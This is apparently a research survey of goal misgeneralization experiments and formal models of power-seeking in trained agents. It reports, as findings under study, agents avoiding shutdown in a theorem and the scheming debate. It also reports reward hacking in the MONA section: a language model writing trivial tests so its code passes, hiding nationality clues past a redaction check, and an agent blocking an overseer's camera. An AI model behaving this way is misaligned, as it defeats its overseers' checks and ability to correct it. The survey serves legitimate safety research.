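An agent that looks three steps ahead leaves the resource alone even if its goal is wrong, but one that looks twenty steps ahead takes it, whether it is pursuing doors or red things. Taking the resource does no harm if it is plentiful. If people need it for something else, a far-sighted agent with the wrong goal harms them, while a short-sighted agent with the same goal would not.

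This is a small instance of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues give the examples of acquiring money and tools, persuading others and preventing changes to one's goals. They add that the scope of the goal matters. An agent that only wants to fetch a cup of coffee has a reason to keep itself running until it has done so, but not afterward.

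### Models in which stronger optimization does more damage

Several mathematical models examine how the harm grows as an agent gets better at pursuing a flawed objective. Most assume that people specified the objective badly, but much of the reasoning depends only on what the agent optimizes, not on how it acquired that objective.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes. If the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because if one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

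Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but the system optimizes only the first two. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose, for illustration, that no value can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
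|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first. A system too weak to get past the even split would leave people better off than at the start, and only a stronger one would leave them worse off. The damage in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited fall in any one of them.

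However, a learned proxy could respond to every attribute and merely be simpler than what people want. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection along these lines by Neth and finds that catastrophic proxies of this kind can exist too.

They also show how little disagreement is needed. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth makes two trains collide, and the agent values it at 1, while people value it at 0. A standard model of optimizing power makes the probability that the agent chooses a setting proportional to $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the agent's value for the setting and $k$ is its power. At $k=0$ the agent chooses at random and causes a collision 25% of the time. With the same error in its values, it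 causes a collision 70% of the time at $k=10$ and over 99% of the time at $k=50$.

The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so a single misvalued setting becomes harder to find by testing. Cross and colleagues prove that, if people consider no outcome perfect, only exact agreement on every outcome excludes all catastrophic proxies. Like the theorem on standard training, this proves only that such proxies exist. A single misvalued outcome is catastrophic only if people consider it among the worst and the agent ranks it above all others, and most small errors would not meet both conditions.

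A central idea in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is that an agent must be competent to do damage. The paper compares an agent that acts without any information about its environment with one that knows the environment thoroughly but optimizes an arbitrary objective. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

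Their model may fit goal misgeneralization less well than reward misspecification. It assumes that, given what the designer really wants, the agent's objective carries no further information about the environment. But the training environment shapes the goal an agent learns by trial and error, so that goal may well carry such information.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to estimate how common a harmful result would be. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then consider the agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on, and ask how many of the compatible goals make carrying on the better choice.

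The proof works by swapping the rewards of two states. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once but can return repeatedly to some other states, so shutting down is optimal only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than each of these. Swapping its reward with that of one of these states makes avoiding shutdown optimal instead. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so the altered goal is still compatible with training. If $n$ states can be swapped with the shutdown state in this way, every compatible goal that makes shutdown optimal has $n$ counterparts that make avoiding it optimal. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if $n=9$.

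The number of suitable states depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor γ. A state that the agent can reach in $d$ steps and then stay in is suitable if $\gamma^{d-1}/(1-\gamma)>1$. Such a state must be one step away when γ is 0.5, but can be up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9 and up to 459 when γ is 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the future therefore has more ways to do better than shutting down.

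Krakovna and Kramar list the strong assumptions behind this result: the agent learns a goal, every goal compatible with its training is equally likely, rewards are never negative, and the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state. The last assumption excludes an agent that faced similar shutdown decisions in training and whose goal reflects them. The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely has attracted the most criticism.

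### Objections to counting goals

Krakovna and Kramar's result is a form of counting argument. *Counting arguments in ai safety* describes this as the argument that, because a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong, yet trained networks do generalize to new problems. Belrose and Pope are mainly arguing against the claim that AI systems will probably scheme, meaning that they will pretend to agree with their developers while planning to pursue other goals.

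Ordinary training tends to avoid solutions that generalize badly, even though they are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to their probability.

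Commenters on the essay replied that the count should cover the network's parameter settings rather than functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. One commenter argued that most goals compatible with training are still unwanted when goals are weighted by their number of settings. Another answered that the same argument would wrongly imply that language models cannot follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training. The same commenter pointed to Langosco and colleagues' coin game, where placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Many strange goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin.

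Weighting goals by simplicity favours the intended goal only where that goal is simpler than the remaining proxies. In the red-door mazes, "reach something red" may well be simpler than the intended goal, and the weighting would then favour it. Training situations that distinguish the intended goal from simple proxies matter because they rule those proxies out, leaving only more contrived alternatives.

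Abdel Sadek, Friedl and Cross and their colleagues claim only that a bad outcome is possible, so the criticism does not affect their results. It does affect the figure of $n/(n+1)$. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown up to $c$ times as likely as each of its counterparts, the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown falls to $n/(n+c)$. With nine suitable states, a ninefold preference reduces it from 90% to 50%. The theorem does not include a way to estimate $c$.

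Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system will store its goal separately from the skills that serve it. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour and argue that training usually works better when it shapes a whole network for particular tasks than when it builds a general planner with a goal that can be swapped. Their view weakens the argument that better planning makes a wrong goal worse, because that argument treats prediction and scoring as separate parts that can improve independently. Goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it is still possible on this view, since their definition concerns behaviour.

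Even an explicit search may not pursue its objective flexibly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect more search to produce plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room continually and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's administrator. The patient still goes without surgery, so the system could fail completely at its intended goal, but it would not spread the damage by pursuing resources and influence. Unlike the agent in Ngo and colleagues' example, the hospital system never predicts what its plans would lead to. The objection is therefore weaker against systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions. Richens and colleagues' theorem leads us to expect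 such learning in agents that are competent at long and varied goals.

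## Experiments that change the variety of the training environment

In theory, standard training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. Experiments are needed to find out how rare these situations must be for real networks, and whether other kinds of variety matter. Researchers have run them in simple video games and mazes, where they can generate as many levels as they like and control how the levels differ.

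### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a collection that OpenAI built to study generalization. Each game generates its levels automatically, so an agent has to learn strategies that work in many layouts instead of memorizing a few sequences of moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and tries to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

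After training on 100,000 layouts, the agents were good at reaching the end of a level but had not learned the intended goal, which was to get the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end.

The coin did have some influence on the agents' behavior. An agent that runs right will sometimes bump into a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline.

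Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents on mixtures in which some levels had the coin in a random place. The agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of levels (about 2,000 in 100,000) had randomly placed coins, and larger fractions helped more. A miss counted as goal misgeneralization only if the agent went on to reach the end of the level, which excluded agents that died or got stuck on the way. The 2,000 levels mattered because they were the only ones in which going right was a losing strategy.

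### Location and colour in mazes

In another Procgen game, the agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it on many different mazes but always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and increased the size of that region from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the mice did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the mice kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

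The result is less surprising if the proxy goal can change along with the training mazes. Suppose the cheese can be in any cell of a square four cells wide. It is then in the corner in only one maze in 16, so almost every maze distinguishes "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner". But a mouse could still do well by heading for the upper right and looking for cheese there. For that looser proxy, the share of distinguishing mazes, α, would be close to zero. In CoinRun, the randomly placed coins could be anywhere the agent could reach, so heading for a rough location would not have worked. How much the distinguishing levels differ from the usual pattern may therefore matter as much as how many there are.

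In a second maze experiment, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line that was in a different place each time, so location was no longer a clue. Langosco and colleagues then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

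Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since the training reward fitted "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" equally well. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization if the designers meant the mouse to collect lines. Only a red line or a yellow gem during training would have given the mouse any evidence about which property mattered.

### How rare is too rare?

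The CoinRun results suggest that 2% of levels can be enough, but Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α over a much wider range in three games of their own, each on a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
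| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate because a few levels in the last column don't separate the two goals, for example when walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs one key for each chest, so it can use at most three of the ten keys in a distinguishing level. A mouse that values keys for their own sake makes long detours to collect the keys it can't use.

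Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with α between 0.00001 (one level in 100,000) and 0.1 (one in ten). For comparison, they also trained some with α at 0 and 1. Under standard training, the program drew new levels from the same mixture throughout. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

Standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. At low α, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal of going to the corner or the dish, so the failures were not a general loss of skill. Keys and Chests has no simple proxy score, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys the mouse was carrying, since it could never need more than three at once. That count followed the same pattern.

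The 10% threshold is high for such a simple game, but a mouse that always goes to the corner loses little reward when distinguishing levels are rare. CoinRun may be easier because an agent that runs right often passes close to the coin, and so discovers by accident that the coin matters.

These thresholds also depend on other features of the experiment. In Cheese on a Dish, the network receives the maze as a stack of grids that mark where things are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they gave the dish one grid as well, standard training became fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding more dish grids made standard training much more likely to fail. The same levels and α could therefore produce different goals, depending on how prominent the proxy was in the network's input.

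Longer training helped a little in this game. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended standard training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, the agents trained at α = 0.1% gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower values of α, the extra training brought diminishing returns. This fits the theorem on standard training, since a longer run should bring the policy closer to the best one and so reduce the tolerance ε.

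### Selecting levels by regret

If levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal are too rare in the ordinary training mixture, an algorithm can search for levels where the agent's regret is high. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret only when the cheese is elsewhere, so the algorithm can find those levels even if nobody knows the proxy goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such algorithms. Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR, works as follows:

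1. The program generates a batch of levels from the usual mixture, and the agent plays them without learning from them.
2. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level and stores the levels with the highest regret, up to 4,096 in total.
3. At other times, the agent trains on stored levels, and the program updates its regret estimates for them.

If α is 0.1% and a batch contains 256 levels, a distinguishing level turns up about once in four batches. Under standard training, the agent would play that level and then move on to others, but PLR can store it and replay it repeatedly until the agent does well in it.

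The other algorithm, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not allow edits that turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But once ACCEL had found one distinguishing level, it could fill the store with variations of that level.

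Both algorithms depend on how well the agent could have done in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of working this out. One uses the highest reward the agent has earned in that level, which requires no special knowledge of the game. The other calculates the best possible result exactly, which in the cheese games only requires finding the shortest path through the maze.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents with the intended goal at α = 1%, where standard training failed, and some methods worked at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret did best, remaining robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. This order makes sense because PLR can only repeat levels it has already sampled, and it won't prioritize a useful level if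 the regret estimate is too low.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up in 122 mazes with identical walls but different cheese positions. Several agents found the cheese in most positions but still failed in others. A good average score can therefore hide failures in particular situations.

With α at zero, PLR and the main version of ACCEL failed in the same way as standard training, because no selection method can store a level that never occurs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version avoided the problem even at α = 0, because its edits supplied the distinguishing levels that the original mixture lacked. The designers still had to allow the cheese's position to change, even if they didn't know that it mattered.

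Selecting the levels in which the agent earns the least reward works badly because in some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Such mazes made up about 18% of ordinary Cheese in the Corner levels, but about 80% of the stored levels in most runs that selected for low reward. The agents learned so little from these mazes that they failed even in ordinary levels. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because no policy could do better in an impossible maze, so the agent's regret there is zero.

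### Why regret failed in Keys and Chests

The exception to these good results was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own best performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to earn a high reward by chance in levels with few chests.

Suppose a mouse has learned to gather keys and usually opens one chest in a level with ten keys and three chests. If it has never opened more than one there, its best result equals its usual result, so its estimated regret is zero, although its real regret is about two chests. In an ordinary level with plenty of chests, the same mouse may once have opened three and now open two on average, so its estimated regret is one. The program therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the one that would have exposed the mistake.

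ACCEL then makes the error worse by creating edited copies of the levels it has wrongly chosen. The same biased estimates affected PLR less because it does not make edited copies. In this game, neither algorithm raised the proportion of distinguishing levels when it relied on estimated regret, although both did in the cheese games.

Exact regret solved the problem, but it required a calculation designed for this game. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level. For every level, the program checked all 21,600 ways to choose three keys, three chests and a workable order for collecting them. That is practical for a small puzzle, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly as a task gets longer.

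This is one of the few cases where planning demand affects how well training can correct a wrong goal. An agent that usually misses the cheese may occasionally reach it by accident, and one success is enough to show that it could have done better. Accidental success is much less likely when the task requires several steps in the right order. Regret-based training may therefore be weakest in the tasks that require the most planning, although a single game is weak evidence for a general rule.

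### Training on one goal and then another

In the experiments so far, each agent trained on a single mixture of levels. But developers often train current AI systems in several stages with different objectives, and an earlier stage may affect what the system pursues later. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, studies this in 8-by-8 mazes whose walls change every episode. The agent earns a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross.

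Brown and Young used three colours and four shapes as training goals, which gave 12 objects. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal. This produced 108 agents. Additional training with distractors (objects that give no reward) brought the total to 298.

They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals in training. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

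Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests. Brown and Young checked whether they did by giving each object a score $s$ for each agent. If the scores describe the agent's preferences well, the probability that it chooses object A over object B should be

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses could not fit this formula. Brown and Young worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, their predictions of which object the agent would choose more often were correct in about 90% of cases. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even among objects they had never seen. This doesn't show that the agents planned, since a simple habit of moving towards anything cross-shaped would also produce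 coherent scores.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, although one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young connect the general preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, which are designed for images. But the mouse that chose the yellow gem over the red line also had a convolutional network, and it chose by colour. The particular colours and shapes evidently matter too, so it is hard to predict the proxy from the type of network alone.

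Agents trained on one object and then on another often continued to value features of the first object, even if the second did not share them. If both objects had a feature in common, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more strongly. It then learned to value the new feature less than it would have without the earlier training.

### Predicting the learned goal

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. It treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their total reaches a target, and the values of features that the network detects more easily rise more.

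In a simplified version that ignores interactions between features, let $v_g$ be the current value of the goal object and $T$ the target. If feature $i$ has strength $k_i$, training on that object changes the feature's value by

$$\Delta u_i=(T-v_g)\,\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j},$$

where the sum covers the features of the goal object. Brown and Young's fitted model gives strengths of about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for rings, and a target of about 1.43. If all the values start at zero, the simplified version gives these results:

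| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

After training on the red ring, the agent already values red at 0.61. The red cross therefore starts partway to its target value and needs a smaller increase, so the agent learns to value the cross shape less than it otherwise would. The second stage contains no rings, so nothing in it lowers the value of the ring shape. The agent would go to a red cross in a maze that contained nothing else, so its second-stage training would look successful. But it values a red ring at 1.72 and a red cross at 1.43, so it would somewhat prefer the ring if both were present.

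The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies:

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage counts | 0.204 |
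| All stages count, but not their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible scores, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Training history clearly matters, since ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse. The order of the stages had a large effect in particular cases, but accounting for it improved overall accuracy only a little. The model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when Brown and Young disregarded how often the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance.

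Only 23 of the 276 pairs can test for goal misgeneralization. These pairs contain the object that the agent was most recently trained to reach, so the agent can pass up its intended goal for another object. The other pairs show which features the agent values when that goal is absent. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one training algorithm, and they trained each agent once, in at most two stages. Their model is promising for predicting proxies in small mazes, but it assumes that values add up across features, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

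### Which kind of variety changed

These experiments all used varied levels, but they differed in what they changed between one agent's training and another's.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with random coins | Distinguishing share | Method of generating levels |
| Cheese near the corner | Range of cheese positions, and with it the distinguishing share | Method of generating mazes |
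| Yellow line, then yellow gem or red line | Nothing in training, only the test | Colour and shape of the training goal |
| The three games with α from 0.00001 to 0.1 | Distinguishing share | Method of placing walls |
| Two-stage training | Goal object, distractors and order of the stages | Method of generating mazes |

None of the experiments compared agents trained on few layouts with agents trained on many at the same α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest with an additional test of Cheese in the Corner. They kept α fixed and changed how far from the corner the cheese could be in the distinguishing levels. Standard training gave poor results whether the cheese stayed close to the corner or could be anywhere in the maze, so greater variety among the distinguishing levels did not make up for their rarity. But the test did not change the variety of the wall layouts, which theory connects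 to better navigation and possibly to planning.

The CoinRun experiment also lacks a comparison with less varied training. It shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal despite training on 100,000 different levels, but not that 100,000 levels made this more likely than 100 would have. Langosco and colleagues rely on earlier work by Karl Cobbe and colleagues for the claim that agents need varied training to become competent enough to misgeneralize.

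The experiments with different values of α support the idea that added variety could cause harm by diluting the distinguishing levels with ordinary ones. In two of the three games, reducing α from 10% to 1% made standard training fail. Longer training might offset some of this dilution. In Cheese on a Dish, standard training gave good results both with 200 million steps at α = 1% and with 1.5 billion steps at α = 0.1%. The first includes 2 million steps in distinguishing levels, and the second roughly 1.5 million. The number of times an agent meets a distinguishing level may therefore matter as well as the share of such levels, in which case adding ordinary levels would do the most damage when the length of training stays the same.

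## Experiments with multi-step tasks and longer horizons

Most of the games in the last section need little planning. For example, a mouse looking for cheese only has to find a path to it. In other experiments, the agent has to do one thing before it can do another, or its actions affect the rewards it can get much later. If needing to plan makes goal misgeneralization more likely, these tasks are the most likely to show the effect.

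### Collecting keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues created the original Keys and Chests in 2022 by adapting a Procgen game called Heist. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the agent loses the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

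In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It earned much less reward than in training. Detours for spare keys explain some of this loss. Langosco and colleagues reduced a reward's value by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a 50-step detour takes about 5% off the value of a chest. The agent sometimes lost more reward by spending the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner, while chests stayed closed.

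Planning demand and situations missing from training both contributed. The task has an intermediate step, collecting keys, which gave the agent a proxy with more frequent feedback than opening chests. The agent kept this proxy because keys were always scarce in training, so it never learned that a key could be worthless. The later version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same two steps, but standard training stopped failing once about a tenth of the levels had surplus keys, so an intermediate step alone is not enough to cause the failure.

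It is also doubtful that this agent was planning. An agent that planned how to collect more keys would have no reason to chase keys it already had, unless it mistook the display for part of the maze. A learned attraction to anything that looks like a key would explain the behaviour more simply. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

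In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues tested what happens when an agent runs for longer than it did in training. The game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent and are faster than it because they sometimes move twice in a turn. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

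Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They discarded the best and worst run of each set and tested the rest on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters and collected fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

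A spare shield carries no penalty, so the harm is the apples the agent could have collected in the meantime. The 25-step agents still collected some apples, and their behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields.

The agents with the longest training episodes had the right goal, but this may not contradict the claim that longer horizons increase the risk, because episode length changed two things at once. In longer episodes, the agents had more reason to plan ahead, since a shield can prevent a loss many steps later. They also encountered grids without monsters, which were rare in the first 25 steps. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to this greater diversity of situations, which is plausible because preferring apples when there are no monsters takes hardly any planning.

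A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by training agents on 25-step episodes, some of which start without monsters. If those agents switched to apples in the long test, a lack of training without monsters would be enough to explain the original failure.

### Cutting down the last tree

In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, the agent's own improvement creates the unfamiliar situations. The grid has 10 by 10 squares and up to ten trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow more slowly when few are left. If $n$ trees are standing and $n$ is below ten, the chance that a new one appears is

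$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

Treating this as the chance at each step gives the following growth rates:

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

The agent acts in 256 copies of this grid and learns as it goes. The grids never reset, so the effects of its earlier actions persist. At first it moves at random and rarely chops anything, and most grids have ten trees. As it becomes more skilful, its reward rises, but it keeps chopping even when only one to three trees are left. Most of the grids lose all their trees, and the agent earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the last few trees alone, and the forest recovers. By the end of training, it chops readily only when at least seven trees are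 standing.

In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and because none could grow back, it could never earn another point. This permanent loss of reward is the most severe harm in any of these experiments, and the agent could cause it only because it had become good at chopping.

Here too, the need to plan ahead and the gaps in the agent's experience both matter. Chopping the last tree earns a point immediately, whereas sparing it yields another tree only after about 12 steps, so an agent that gives little weight to later rewards has little reason to wait. The agent had also rarely seen a grid with so few trees. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more, and its experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably".

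It is less clear that this is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues say the intended goal requires the capability to chop trees at a given speed, which the agent had. However, the agent may not have learned that trees grow back slowly in a nearly empty grid. If so, it might have been trying to maximize long-term reward but misjudged the consequences of its actions. The slow recovery does not settle the question, because an agent can learn almost nothing in a grid with no trees.

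### Following a partner that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues designed both gridworlds to produce goal misgeneralization, and they point out that such examples provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice. By contrast, the agent that followed an anti-expert from one coloured sphere to the next came from another team, which had trained it for other purposes.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), agents were trained to learn from an expert partner's demonstrations. The expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent had to remember the order of the spheres and continue alone. A comparison agent whose expert never disappeared scored better early in training, but it came to depend on the expert and could not solve the task without it. The disappearances prevented this dependence, but they gave the agent no reason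 to check whether its partner was right, since the partner never made mistakes.

The training programme also adjusted task difficulty, world complexity and the expert's behaviour to keep the task at a suitable level. Agents trained without these adjustments never learned to navigate complex worlds. This comparison gives some evidence that varied training produces capable agents, although the programme controlled difficulty as well as variety.

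Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds 32 metres across, with five spheres and randomly generated obstacles. They ran 100 trials with each kind of partner, so the agent's negative score with the anti-expert was not the result of one unlucky layout.

The main explanation is that training included no unreliable partners, but planning demand may have contributed indirectly. Five spheres have 120 possible orders, and an agent that works alone has to try some of them, accept penalties and remember the results. An agent that follows a reliable partner avoids this. A demanding task can therefore make a proxy attractive because the proxy requires *less* planning than the intended goal. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, as Shah and colleagues report it, suggests training with a wider range of partners, which would add the missing situations without making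 the task shorter.

### Training agents to look less far ahead

To study planning more directly, researchers can change how far ahead training looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did this with a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by all the rewards that follow it. MONA counts only the immediate reward, plus a score from an overseer who judges how useful the action seems for the future:

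$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r_{\text{immediate}}+r_{\text{approval}}.$$

The agent can still learn to pursue a distant goal, but training gives it no incentive to take steps whose usefulness the overseer cannot see.

One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. This scores higher than pushing in one box if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

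Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look, while keeping the grid and the rewards the same. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent trained to look one step ahead did what the designers wanted, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

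Two two-step tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed a similar contrast. In one, the model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward when its code passed its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code. MONA used the same rewards and produced code that did better on independent tests. In the other task, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on the loan. Ordinary training taught it to hide clues to the nationality in the rewritten text, such as by describing the same finances more or less favourably. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.

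These experiments are good evidence that a longer horizon can lead to more harmful strategies when the objective is wrong. However, the wrong objective came from the designers' reward, so these are cases of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. Farquhar and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, noting that reward hacking (earning a high reward through behaviour the designers do not want) can occur even when an agent generalizes perfectly. They also cite Jiang and colleagues (2016), who found that a shorter horizon reduced overfitting, a failure of generalization, but did not study proxy goals.

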